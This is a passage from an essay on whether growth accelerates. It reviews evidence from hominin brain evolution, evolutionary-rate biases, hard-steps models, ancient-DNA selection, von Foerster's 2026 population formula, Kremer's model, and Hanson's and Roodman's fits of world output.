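Hominins are humans and the extinct species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest had brains of around 350 ml, while people of the late Stone Age averaged 1,499 ml, a fourfold increase in about seven million years. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives about 450 ml for *Australopithecus*, three million years ago. Together the figures imply that average growth sped up, from about 6% per million years before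 then to 40% per million years afterwards. One exception was *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago and had a brain of roughly 430 ml.

Larger animals tend to have larger brains, so most studies correct for body size. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* compared four models of how far hominin brains exceeded the size expected for their bodies, using a score on which lower is better. A model with a steady trend towards larger brains scored −17.6, and one with an accelerating trend scored −23.4, which is fairly good evidence of acceleration. A model with acceleration but no preferred direction scored almost as well, at −21.9.

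Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, looked for the trend in hominin brain size within individual species. They collected 285 cranial capacities and 431 body masses, and repeated the analysis on a thousand versions of the data and the family tree because dates, species labels and relationships were uncertain. Relative brain size grew within species over time, and faster in later species than in early ones such as *Australopithecus africanus*. The correlation between a species' date and its rate of increase was 0.74.

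Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, grouped fossils into 100,000-year intervals and found two periods of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. Each followed a long period of little change. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also finds repeated stasis, and argues that a process within species should have produced a smoother increase. Growth could still have sped up overall despite these pauses, but they make it harder to trust any one curve.

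Gingerich also estimated the typical change from one generation to the next at 0.15 standard deviations, almost the same as biologists measure in living populations. Brains could therefore have grown faster over the long run without changing unusually fast in any one generation, if more of the small changes went in the same direction.

Püschel and colleagues consider their result consistent with feedback between brain size and social life, technology or language. If larger brains produced richer cultures, and richer cultures favored still larger brains, B would be above zero. Their model tests for acceleration but can't distinguish this feedback from outside causes such as a changing climate. Brains have also shrunk since the late Stone Age while technology and language have kept developing, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the feedback idea.

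### Short intervals and well-remembered events

Even perfectly preserved fossils can give a false impression of acceleration. Suppose a bone never changes in length, but measurement errors make any two specimens differ by about 3%. If the specimens are a thousand years apart, the apparent rate of evolution is 3% per thousand years. If they are a million years apart, it is 0.003%. Comparisons between more recent fossils tend to span shorter intervals, so evolution seems to have become a thousand times faster even though the bone hasn't changed.

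O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024) argue in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* that this effect explains most of the apparent rise in evolutionary rates towards the present. They examined five collections of rates, covering changes in DNA, changes in body size (including a collection by Gingerich), the formation of species and recent extinctions. To test their argument, they shuffled the amounts of change at random among the time intervals and recalculated the rates. In the largest collection, with 5,886 rates, a curve fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation. Curves fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6% on average, so matching each change to its true interval improved the fit very little.

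The shuffling doesn't prove that measurement error is to blame. The result would be similar if animals' traits wandered back and forth, so that they really did change about as much in a thousand years as in a million. Millien (2007), in *Spurious or Island Effect?*, similarly points out that long intervals average fast change with slow change and include reversals. In either case, a slow ancient rate and a fast recent one are comparable only if they cover similar lengths of time.

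One well-studied change in evolutionary rates is a slowdown. *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution* estimates that the bodies of early animals evolved fastest close to the start of the Cambrian, and that the rate then fell steeply before declining more slowly. The pattern held on three competing timescales for early animal evolution. The bias from short recent intervals, which makes recent rates look faster, would tend to hide a slowdown like this one.

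In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil published a well-known graph of milestones from the origin of life through mammals and printing to the computer. The gaps between milestones shrink steadily toward the present. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that several authors have inferred hyperbolic growth from such lists of milestones, and derives the same curve from a combinatorial model.

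Remembering recent events better than older ones can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose a historian lists ten milestones from the last hundred years, ten from the nine hundred years before that and ten from the nine thousand years before that. The average gap shrinks from 900 years to 90 and then to 10, so the pace seems to head for infinity on the day the historian writes the list. A historian who made the same kind of list in 1500 would have seen the pace heading for infinity in 1500.

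The biologist PZ Myers objected that many of the early events on Kurzweil's graph were arbitrary choices. Kurzweil responded by plotting lists from fifteen other sources, which gave much the same line. This fairly answers the charge that he chose events to suit himself, but all the lists come from modern authors, who know the recent past best. The milestones also have no common unit. The first cell and the printing press each count as one event, so there is no output A whose growth rate we could calculate.

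### Sex, oxygen and improbable steps

A better argument that natural selection sped up is that the way it searches has changed. Korotayev and colleagues write that the mechanisms of evolution evolve too. Sex is a clear example. Unlike Lenski's bacteria, sexually reproducing organisms can combine useful mutations from different individuals, which should let a large population make much better use of its mutations. The laboratory evidence on evolvability supports the idea that selection can improve its own search, though only on a small scale.

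Biologists often discuss sex alongside major transitions such as the origin of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) and of multicellular bodies. These changes transformed what selection could build, but the effects took a very long time to appear. The common ancestor of all eukaryotes already had sex, and eukaryotes appear in the fossil record about 1.7 billion years ago. Complex multicellular groups, including animals and fungi, diverged only around 800 million years ago. If sex sped up natural selection, fossils show little sign of it for roughly 900 million years.

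One explanation for the long waits is luck. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans took about half of the Sun's ten-billion-year life to appear. He saw no reason why evolution and a star's burning should take similar amounts of time. If intelligent life typically evolves quickly, we should expect to live on a much younger Earth. If it typically takes far longer than stars last, it will usually appear late in the star's life on the few planets where it appears at all. Carter preferred the second possibility, and inferred that our ancestry includes one or two "hard steps", each so unlikely that it never happens on most planets.

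Suppose that evolution must complete *n* hard steps in order, each with a small and constant chance per year. On the few planets where all of them happen before the habitable period ends, their dates are distributed like *n* random points within that period. On average, step *m* happens after a fraction *m*/(*n* + 1) of the period, so three steps would come about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. This even spacing doesn't depend on which step is hardest. If the great transitions were hard steps, their dates show no acceleration, and we can learn almost nothing from them about how fast evolution normally completes such steps.

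Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether any of the steps leading to intelligent life was highly improbable. They compared eight published lists of candidate steps. All eight include the origin of life and of *Homo sapiens*, six include eukaryotes, and five include oxygen-producing photosynthesis. A step is usually judged improbable because the trait evolved only once, unlike eyes, which evolved perhaps forty times. But a trait can also look unique because every other lineage that had it died out. Mills and colleagues propose that the Earth's surface was at first unfit for eukaryotes and animals, and that each appeared when conditions allowed. They offer this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, which they say they have not disproved.

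Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the model but accepts that the planet imposed delays. Current estimates put the Earth's habitable lifetime at 5 or 6 billion years instead of Carter's 10, which by itself would suggest three to six hard steps. Watson then treats each step as the start of a slow change in the whole planet. Traces of oxygen from photosynthesis date back as far as 2.9 billion years, but oxygen rose permanently only about 2.45 billion years ago. With such delays in the model, two or three steps are enough. He considers photosynthesis with oxygen a good candidate, and eukaryotes a possible one. He rules out complex multicellularity because it evolved several times, though he allows that the animal version may be special.

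Both accounts allow for a kind of feedback. Bacteria made the oxygen that later organisms needed, so the products of natural selection changed the conditions under which it operated. But these changes came hundreds of millions of years after their causes, which is very different from a growth rate that rises smoothly with the level already reached.

### Human genes since the last ice age

In *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007), the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues argued that human genetic evolution had sped up greatly in the last 40,000 years. *Admixture-enabled selection for rapid adaptive evolution in the Americas* notes that biologists often regard human adaptation as slow because of low effective population sizes, long generations and the limited supply of new mutations. Hawks and his colleagues reasoned that population growth eases the last of these limits,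 because a larger population produces more useful mutations in each generation. They also found more apparently recent selected variants in living people's DNA than a constant rate of adaptation could explain.

This argument concerns optimisation pressure. Farming and other cultural changes drove most of the population growth, so the cause of the extra mutations lay largely outside the genetic search. This fits the outside-driven path, where the growth rate rises independently of the search's results, better than it fits feedback.

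Hawks and his co-authors had to infer past selection from modern genomes, which can mislead because migration and mixing between populations also change how common a variant is. According to *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations*, ancient DNA showed that an apparently strong signal of selection on fat-processing genes in Native Americans was largely an artefact.

Ancient DNA lets researchers track how common a genetic variant was over time. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) uses DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years. For each variant, the study tested whether knowing when a person lived helped predict how common the variant was, beyond what ancestry explained. It found 479 places in the genome where selection had very probably made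 a variant consistently more or less common. The most any single earlier study had reported was 21, in 2024. A looser threshold implies at least 3,800 cases.

Technology Networks' *Natural Selection Shaped Modern Human Genomes More Than Previously Thought* reported that selection had "actually accelerated" since people took up farming. The direct evidence for this covers only two groups of variants, those linked to immunity and inflammation and those linked to the heart and metabolism. Selection on both was significantly stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming. *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system* points to infectious disease as a likely cause, because its burden grew as people's way of life changed. Indirect evidence also suggests that selection sped up. Populations around the world differ completely at only a handful of places in the genome,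 but they should do so at many if selection this widespread and steady had been going on for tens of thousands of years.

Akbari and colleagues give two compatible explanations for that puzzle. Selection may have intensified in the last ten thousand years, as Hawks's group argued, or it may often change direction, so its effects cancel out. For example, the frequency of a variant of the gene *TYK2* that increases the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, and has since fallen to about 3%. When selection reverses like this, it can be strong for thousands of years and leave little lasting improvement.

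The ages of the variants count against the mechanism Hawks and his co-authors proposed. If population growth had sped up adaptation mainly by supplying new mutations, most of the selected variants should be young. In about a third of cases, selection favoured the ancestral version of the gene, and in another third it favoured a mutation about ten times older than expected under steady selection at the measured strength. At most a third of the variants look like new mutations that selection has favoured since they arose. It seems more likely that farming, crowding and disease changed which existing variants were useful.

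It is unclear how far this applies outside West Eurasia. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tested 7,244 people from Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas, and found 31 signals of selection. The smaller samples and different methods could account for much of the gap between 31 and 479. Even in West Eurasia, Akbari and colleagues attribute only about 2% of the changes in variant frequency to selection in a consistent direction.

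## World population and the equation that reached infinity in November 2026

A larger human population produces more genetic mutations and more inventions, and an invention can cross a continent far faster than a gene. If inventions then allow more people to live, the growth rate should rise with the number of people already alive. World population seemed to follow this pattern so closely for a very long time that three researchers calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

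### A formula with a date in it

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot contrasted people with other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their population levels off as the bottle fills. People can communicate, and the researchers supposed that a larger population might therefore cooperate better against hunger and other dangers. Its growth rate would then rise with its size.

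They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted a curve to them:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The bracket is the number of years left until the equation reaches infinity, and 0.87 of the way through 2026 is 13 November. The curve typically differed from the population estimates by about 7%. In the growth equation, B is one divided by the exponent, or about 1.01, so doubling the population almost exactly doubles the growth rate.

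On a curve like this, the population doubles each time half the remaining time passes. In November 1826, with 200 years left, the formula gives 0.94 billion people. It gives 1.9 billion in 1926, 3.7 billion in 1976 and 7.4 billion in 2001. It also gives the absurd result that a single person was alive 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The exact day was partly a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, according to the University of Illinois alumni profile UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), which calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek". But the formula did fit the population data, and the paper argued that the method had a good record. Using evidence from their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to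 death" rather than starve, since technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations.

### The forecast and the outcome

The United Nations (UN) estimated that about 8.3 billion people were alive in the summer of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. The table compares the formula's mid-year values with actual population. The actual figures up to 1990 come from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the last comes from the UN (2024). The growth rates are yearly averages from each date to the next.

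| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.45 | 2.52 | 1.39% | 1.82% |
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 1.62% | 2.02% |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.69 | 1.93% | 1.86% |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 | 2.40% | 1.81% |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 7.95% | 1.27% |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 | | |

For more than thirty years, the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", published in *Science* in September 1987. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), population fell behind the formula in about 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* still has it ahead in 1994, but the difference is too small to matter.

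The growth rate peaked in the 1960s and fell below the formula's rate during the 1970s. By then the population was so far above the curve that the curve took almost twenty years to catch up. Anyone who checked the forecast by counting people therefore learned that it was failing much later than someone who checked the growth rate.

The paper gave a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the forecast has not strictly expired. But moving the date to 2032 and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged still gives about 33 billion people today, far more than the actual population. The date was also less certain than the margin suggests. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a date around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits reasonably well.

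In its 2024 projections, the UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall slightly by 2100. The formula gives a population above 10.3 billion by the beginning of 2009. Wood Mackenzie expected new UN projections in July 2026 (*Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand*, 2026), but in late October the UN Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as its flagship report.

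### Why more people might mean faster growth

Von Foerster and his co-authors had a good fit and a loose idea about cooperation. Kremer supplied an economic mechanism with three parts.

Ideas differ from most goods because everyone can use them at once. If one farmer eats a loaf, nobody else can eat it, but a million farmers can copy the same plough design. Economists call goods like the design nonrival. Inventing the plough takes no more work if a million people will use it than if a thousand will.

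Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Ten times as many people will make ten times as many inventions, and everyone can use them. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population.

The last part comes from Thomas Malthus. When better technology raises incomes above a certain level, the population grows. The amount of land is fixed, so the extra people drive incomes back down, and over the long run better technology increases the population rather than incomes.

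We can write this in two lines, with T for technology and P for population. If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, then

income per person = T / P^(1/3)

For income to return to the same level each time, P has to rise with the cube of T, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Technology grows at a rate g × P, where g measures how inventive each person is. Hence

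growth rate of population = 3g × P

This is the growth equation with s = 3g and B = 1.

One objection is that China and India had huge populations but did little research when Kremer was writing. Kremer replies that countries borrow most of their technology. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but used ideas from the whole world, so we learn little from comparing countries. He also considers whether poverty makes people less inventive. In that case, extra people could slow technology down, but only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income.

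Another objection is that ideas may get harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate of technology is proportional to P / T. Since T rises with the cube root of P, the growth rate of population is then proportional to P^(2/3). B falls from 1 to 2/3, but population still reaches infinity in a finite time.

A more serious difficulty is that B can be above zero only if the parts of the system interact. Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, reports that most social scientists reject these models because nobody in Tasmania or Hawaii was exchanging inventions with Central Asia in the year 1000. He answers that most people belonged to a connected region very early, even if most of the Earth's land did not. Wheat, barley, cattle and sheep had spread from the Middle East to East Asia by the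 third millennium BC, which is good evidence of contact. Korotayev also treats the hyperbolic growth as evidence that the world was connected, which is circular if the question is whether connection caused the growth.

### Growth rate against population

Kremer's first test used estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, which gave him 37 periods. He regressed the growth rate in each period on the population at its start, and the best-fitting line was

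growth in % a year = 0.524 × population in billions − 0.002

The constant is indistinguishable from zero, as proportionality requires, and the line explains 92% of the variation in growth rates. In Kremer's model, a slope of 0.524 means that each billion people improved the world's technology by about 0.17% a year. Von Foerster's curve has nearly the same slope, though the two studies rely on much of the same historical data.

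The 92% overstates how well the model fits, because a few large modern numbers dominate the calculation. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the slope barely changed but the share fell to 62%. He also estimated B from the data and got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether he included the years after 1960. He advised taking these estimates "with a grain of salt".

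The ancient figures in his table don't fit proportional growth well. In 3000 BC, the population was 14 million and growing by 0.066% a year, more than twelve times the rate on the fitted line. By AD 600, it had grown fourteenfold to 200 million, but its growth rate had fallen to 0.048% a year. Estimates this old are rough, and those for world output are rougher. Growth did speed up over longer spans, from less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC to 0.037% in the next ten thousand years and 0.073% between AD 1 and 1600.

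Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* refits the population record from 10,000 BC to 2023 and finds that growth was exponential and slow at first, then gradually sped up and became hyperbolic only around 1700. We can therefore be confident that growth accelerated, but much less confident that one equation with B = 1 describes all of history.

Even a perfect fit would not establish that feedback caused the growth, because an outside influence that changed over time could produce the same curve. Kremer found that the calendar year explained almost nothing once the regression included population, but he conceded that an exponential function of the year could replace population in the regression entirely. He did rule out one rival theory, in which technology improves itself and the number of people makes no difference. For that theory to match the population record,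 each doubling of technology would have to make its growth rate about eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise by anything close to that much.

If population drives growth, a sudden loss of people should slow growth. In Kremer's figures for Europe, the population fell from 79 million in 1300 to 60 million in 1400, mainly because of the Black Death. It then grew by 0.30% a year for a century, about as fast as in the century before 1300. This doesn't refute Kremer's model, because plague kills people but leaves most of their inventions. The survivors have more land each and higher incomes, so the population rebounds. Invention may have slowed in the meantime, but population figures alone can't show whether it did.

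### Five landmasses cut off by the sea

Kremer's second test compares the histories of separate regions. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If they all started with similar technology and about the same number of people per square kilometre, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have had more advanced technology by the time Columbus sailed. The table gives Kremer's figures for about 1500.

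| Region | People per km² | Population | Land (thousand km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 4.85 | 407 million | 83,980 |
| Americas | 0.36 | 14 million | 38,430 |
| Australia | 0.026 | 200,000 | 7,690 |
| Tasmania | 0.018 to 0.074 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 68 |
| Flinders Island | none | none | 6.8 |

(Kremer's text makes Flinders Island ten times smaller than his table does, but it comes last either way.)

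Technology followed the same order. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians did too, but they lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and any way of making fire, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Four regions can be ordered in 24 ways, so the chance that a random order of technology would match the order of size is 1 in 24. Adding Flinders Island as a fifth region lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

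Those odds are evidence only against a random order, not against other advantages of size. A large landmass has more climates and wild species, so its people are more likely to find plants and animals worth domesticating. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Jared Diamond made this central to his explanation of the Old World's lead. His account predicts much the same ranking as Kremer's, and five landmasses are too few to distinguish the two.

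The regions also differed in ways unrelated to size. More than half of Australia is desert, while most of Tasmania has a fairly good climate, and their ranges of population density overlap. Kremer argues that Tasmania would have the lower density if we counted only good land. The regions also became separated at different times, and Flinders Island probably became an island only 8,700 years ago.

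Kremer also tried to predict the densities themselves, not just their ranking. He set the strength of the population effect so that the model matched the Old World's actual density in 1500, then applied it to the other regions. The model gives 0.031 people per square kilometre for Tasmania and 0.034 for Australia, both reasonable. For the Americas it gives 0.056, less than a sixth of the actual figure. Starting with more people and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region raises the estimate for the Americas to about 0.2.

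The bigger problem is that the population effect has to be more than six times as strong as in the regression. With the regression's slope, the Old World would have had about 3 million people in 1500 instead of 407 million. Kremer attributes part of the gap to the regression treating the world as one connected unit, and admits that his simplest equation may also be at fault. The landmass comparison moderately supports the idea that small, isolated populations fall behind, and Tasmania's loss of tools suggests that larger populations help people keep ideas as well as find them, but neither establishes that growth was proportional to population.

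### Rising incomes and smaller families

In the loop, people produce ideas, ideas raise output, and output supports more people. The last step failed in the twentieth century because of the demographic transition, which the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* describes as the historic shift towards longer lives and smaller families.

Kremer's simple model assumes that the population adjusts instantly to better technology. In his fuller model, the loop cannot go on because people can only have children so fast. The growth rate of technology keeps rising with population until people can no longer multiply quickly enough to use up the gains, and incomes then begin to rise.

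Extra income raises the number of surviving children when people are poor, but lowers it once incomes are high enough. Kremer cites several explanations from other economists for this reversal. When wages are higher, parents give up more income for the time they spend raising a child, especially women as their pay catches up with men's. Parents may also invest more in each child's education. Once incomes pass the turning point, better technology slows population growth by making people richer.

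The average number of children per woman was about four in the mid-1970s, according to dpa-AFX. The UN's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) puts it at 3.3 around 1990 and 2.3 in 2024, not far above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population constant. The population has already peaked in 63 countries and areas. Kremer's regression line would give growth of 4.3% a year at a population of 8.2 billion, while the UN's projection implies an average of about 0.4% over the next sixty years.

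*1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes this as a break in the loop between population and technology. People still found ideas, everyone could still use them, and output still grew, but the extra output raised incomes instead of the number of inventors.

Nobody could have predicted the slowdown in population growth from von Foerster's formula, because it includes population and the date but not income, wages or schooling. Fitting the curve more precisely would not have helped. The newest data in 1960 also suggested the opposite of a slowdown, since population was growing faster than the curve.

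However, anyone could have worked out in 1960, from simple biology, that the pattern had to end by the early 2000s. The formula requires growth of 4% a year by 2002, which is about as fast as any country has grown through births alone, and 10% a year by 2017, which would mean doubling every seven years. This calculation would not have shown whether famine, war or smaller families would end the pattern, or that the change was only a few years away.

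Kremer's model includes falling fertility, but he published it about thirty years after population growth had peaked, and he made fertility respond to income because economists had already observed that response. The model implies that population growth must eventually slow, but it doesn't predict when.

In their closing remarks, von Foerster and colleagues wrote that people would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or just over two children per family, to hold the population steady. They thought society would have to bring this about deliberately, expected it to be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one proposal. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, IBTimes UK reports.

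## World output over ten thousand years

After the 1960s, population growth slowed, but incomes kept rising, so output kept growing. Gross world product, the total value of what the world produces in a year, depends on both the number of people and how much each produces. Its growth clearly sped up over the very long run, but economists disagree about how. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes long periods of growth at a constant rate, with rare jumps to a much faster rate. Roodman describes a single process in which the growth rate has always depended on output.

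### How economists estimate ancient output

Nobody measured world output before modern times. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated income per person back to 1820, and later back to AD 1. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, by the economist Brad De Long (1998), goes back a million years. Between 1820 and about the Second World War, population grew faster when people were richer, and each extra percentage point of yearly population growth was associated with another $1,165 of average income. De Long assumed that the same relationship held earlier, used it to estimate income per person from population growth, and multiplied that income by population to get output.

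De Long's early output figures are therefore derived from his population figures. Between 10,000 BC and AD 1500, output in his series grows 158-fold. Population accounts for a factor of 106, and income per person, which he also estimated from population growth, accounts for the remaining factor of 1.5. Nearly all the experts he consulted gave similar population figures, but De Long warned that this agreement does not make them correct. Roodman explains that the experts copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

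Roodman rejects De Long's shortcut because it applies a pattern from a time when incomes were escaping subsistence to a time when they were not. He uses Maddison's figures from AD 1 onwards, assumes an income of $400 a person in 10,000 BC and earlier, and fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. Between AD 1 and 1000, income per person falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's figures but rises from $404 to $494 with De Long's shortcut.

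Roodman's gap-filling also makes world income fall slightly in the century of the Black Death, when historians think European incomes rose. A disaster of that size could have been a good test of whether growth depends on output, but not with income figures derived from population.

De Long also quadruples the growth in income after 1800, because about three-quarters of today's spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. Output grows 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 with this adjustment and 59-fold without it. Hanson uses the larger figure. Roodman leaves the adjustment out, since goods also improved between 800 and 1800 and nobody knows by how much.

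### Hunting, farming and industry

Hanson pictures the economy as a few sectors, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing sector can exist for centuries without anyone noticing, because it is such a small part of the whole. Once it overtakes the older sector, the whole economy grows at the new rate. If x and y are the sizes of the old and new sectors, he combines them as

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

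When a is 1, this is the sum of the two. The changeover is sharper when a is larger and very gradual when a is close to zero. The best-fitting value of a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers competed with hunters for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

The table follows the May 2000 version of the paper. The growth column compares output at the end of each mode with what the earlier modes alone would have produced.

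| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest | Growth it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | over 590-fold so far |

Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. To forecast a fourth mode, Hanson assumes that the next jump will be like the earlier ones. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by 250 gives 9 days, and dividing it by 140 gives 16 days. A third ratio, which compares hunting with the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled every 34 million years, gives about 15 days. In the final abstract, Hanson writes that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

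"Weakly" is fair, because there have been only two jumps in output and brain size is not a measure of output. The hunting mode depends on very few population figures, chiefly about 10,000 people in 2 million BC, half a million in 750,000 BC and 4 million in 10,000 BC. Roodman points out that the first counts only the breeding population from which we descend, not everyone alive. The second appears to be an arithmetical error, since the density and land area in its source give 9.65 million, which would mean that the population shrank over the next 740,000 years.

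The forecast also depends on the formula. A plain sum of four exponentials fits nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but it puts an extra mode between farming and industry. The jumps between modes are then smaller, and the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. Hanson first announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), giving a range of one month to four years.

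The timing of the next growth mode is no more certain. If the industrial mode added as much growth as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson also fitted his models to data up to 1900 and used them to forecast growth in the twentieth century. Output grew 37-fold. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, and the three-mode model, which he prefers, predicted 22-fold.

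Growth within each mode is exponential, so B is zero there. But the growth rate rises with output from one mode to the next, and the two jumps between modes imply an average B of about 0.9. Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy has more chances to discover one. Output would then affect growth in his account too, but only at the jumps.

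### One process with random shocks

In words close to Roodman's own informal version, his model is

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is output. The first term is the growth equation used throughout, and represents the part of output that people put back into producing more. The constant δ allows for steady losses, such as knowledge that people forget. The shocks stand for everything else, from epidemics to lucky inventions. A shock has lasting effects, because it changes output and therefore all later growth. The wheel might come a thousand years earlier in one possible history and never in another.

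Roodman built this model because earlier researchers mostly fitted a curve and treated any deviation from it as error, which lets any curve count as a fit. His model gives a probability distribution for output at each date, based on output at the previous date, so we can tell when actual output was unlikely under the model.

He also has a theoretical reason to expect acceleration. Technology, capital, population and education all depend partly on output in the long run. In a simulation with these four inputs, output either decays or explodes. In two runs whose starting supplies of the scarcer inputs differed by only 0.3%, output decayed in one and exploded around the year 1800 in the other. Standard economic models produce steady growth because they assume some input grows at a steady rate for reasons outside the model.

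Roodman's preferred fit, which uses 36 dates from 10,000 BC to 2019, gives a B of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. Doubling output therefore raises the growth rate by about 47%, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. Starting from output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite in the fitted model is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. The model's probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10^−69.

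This tiny probability excludes the chance that the model is wrong, which is far larger. It also depends heavily on the data used. Including three prehistoric dates and yearly figures after 1950 lowers it to 5 × 10^−139, although the median date moves later, to 2060. In the same version, humanity has a 97.8% chance of never taking off if the model starts a million years ago. Either our ancestors were very lucky or the model lacks something important, and Roodman says it surely does.

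The estimate of B varies less, from 0.43 to 0.63 across his four choices of dates. A separate analysis in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives about 0.5 to 0.75. Lowering or raising all the ancient output figures within wide margins of error shifts the median date only to 2050 or 2043. Errors that all run in the same direction therefore have little effect on the median date, but this does not test errors that change the shape of the early record.

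### Why infinity is not a forecast

Roodman does not expect infinite output. He discusses three things that the model omits and that would matter more as growth sped up.

The equation treats growth as continuous, with every invention and investment taking effect everywhere at once. That is a reasonable approximation at 1% a year but probably not at 1% an hour. Correcting it would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous.

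The model also holds constant the shares of output that people consume and invest. People whose incomes were doubling every few months would surely change their plans, perhaps by saving less because they expected to be much richer soon.

Physics also limits output, since all production uses energy and materials, and the Earth receives a limited amount of usable energy from the Sun and its own interior. Roodman reran his simulation with natural resources that production depletes and that renew slowly. The same feedback made output begin to explode, but then resources collapsed and output fell to zero. He takes the infinity in his model as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and thinks it could either collapse or grow far beyond today's size, most plausibly through AI.

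Roodman concludes that forecasters should take extreme outcomes more seriously. The usual forecast is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he argued that giving his model even a little weight makes very large changes in output noticeably more likely. We can accept this argument without trusting the date of 2047.

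### Slower growth since about 1970

For the last half-century, growth has been slower than the fitted curve predicts. Without the allowance for new goods, De Long's figures give world growth of 4.6% a year in the 1950s and 5.2% in the 1960s, but 3.8% in the 1970s and 3.2% in the 1980s. According to Roodman, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. With B at 0.55, the roughly fivefold rise in output since 1970 should have made the growth rate about two and a half times as high, but it is nearly 30% lower than in the 1960s.

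If output follows a hyperbola, the time left before it reaches infinity is 1 / (B × growth rate). A median date of 2047 is 28 years after 2019, which would require growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, far above the actual rate. At 3.7%, about 50 years would be left, putting the date around 2070.

Roodman's median forecast date was 2031 using data up to 2000, but 2047 using data up to 2019. The same problem appears in his statistical tests, where output ranks higher and higher within the model's predicted range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, then lower at each date from 1960. Independent shocks would rarely produce such long runs in one direction.

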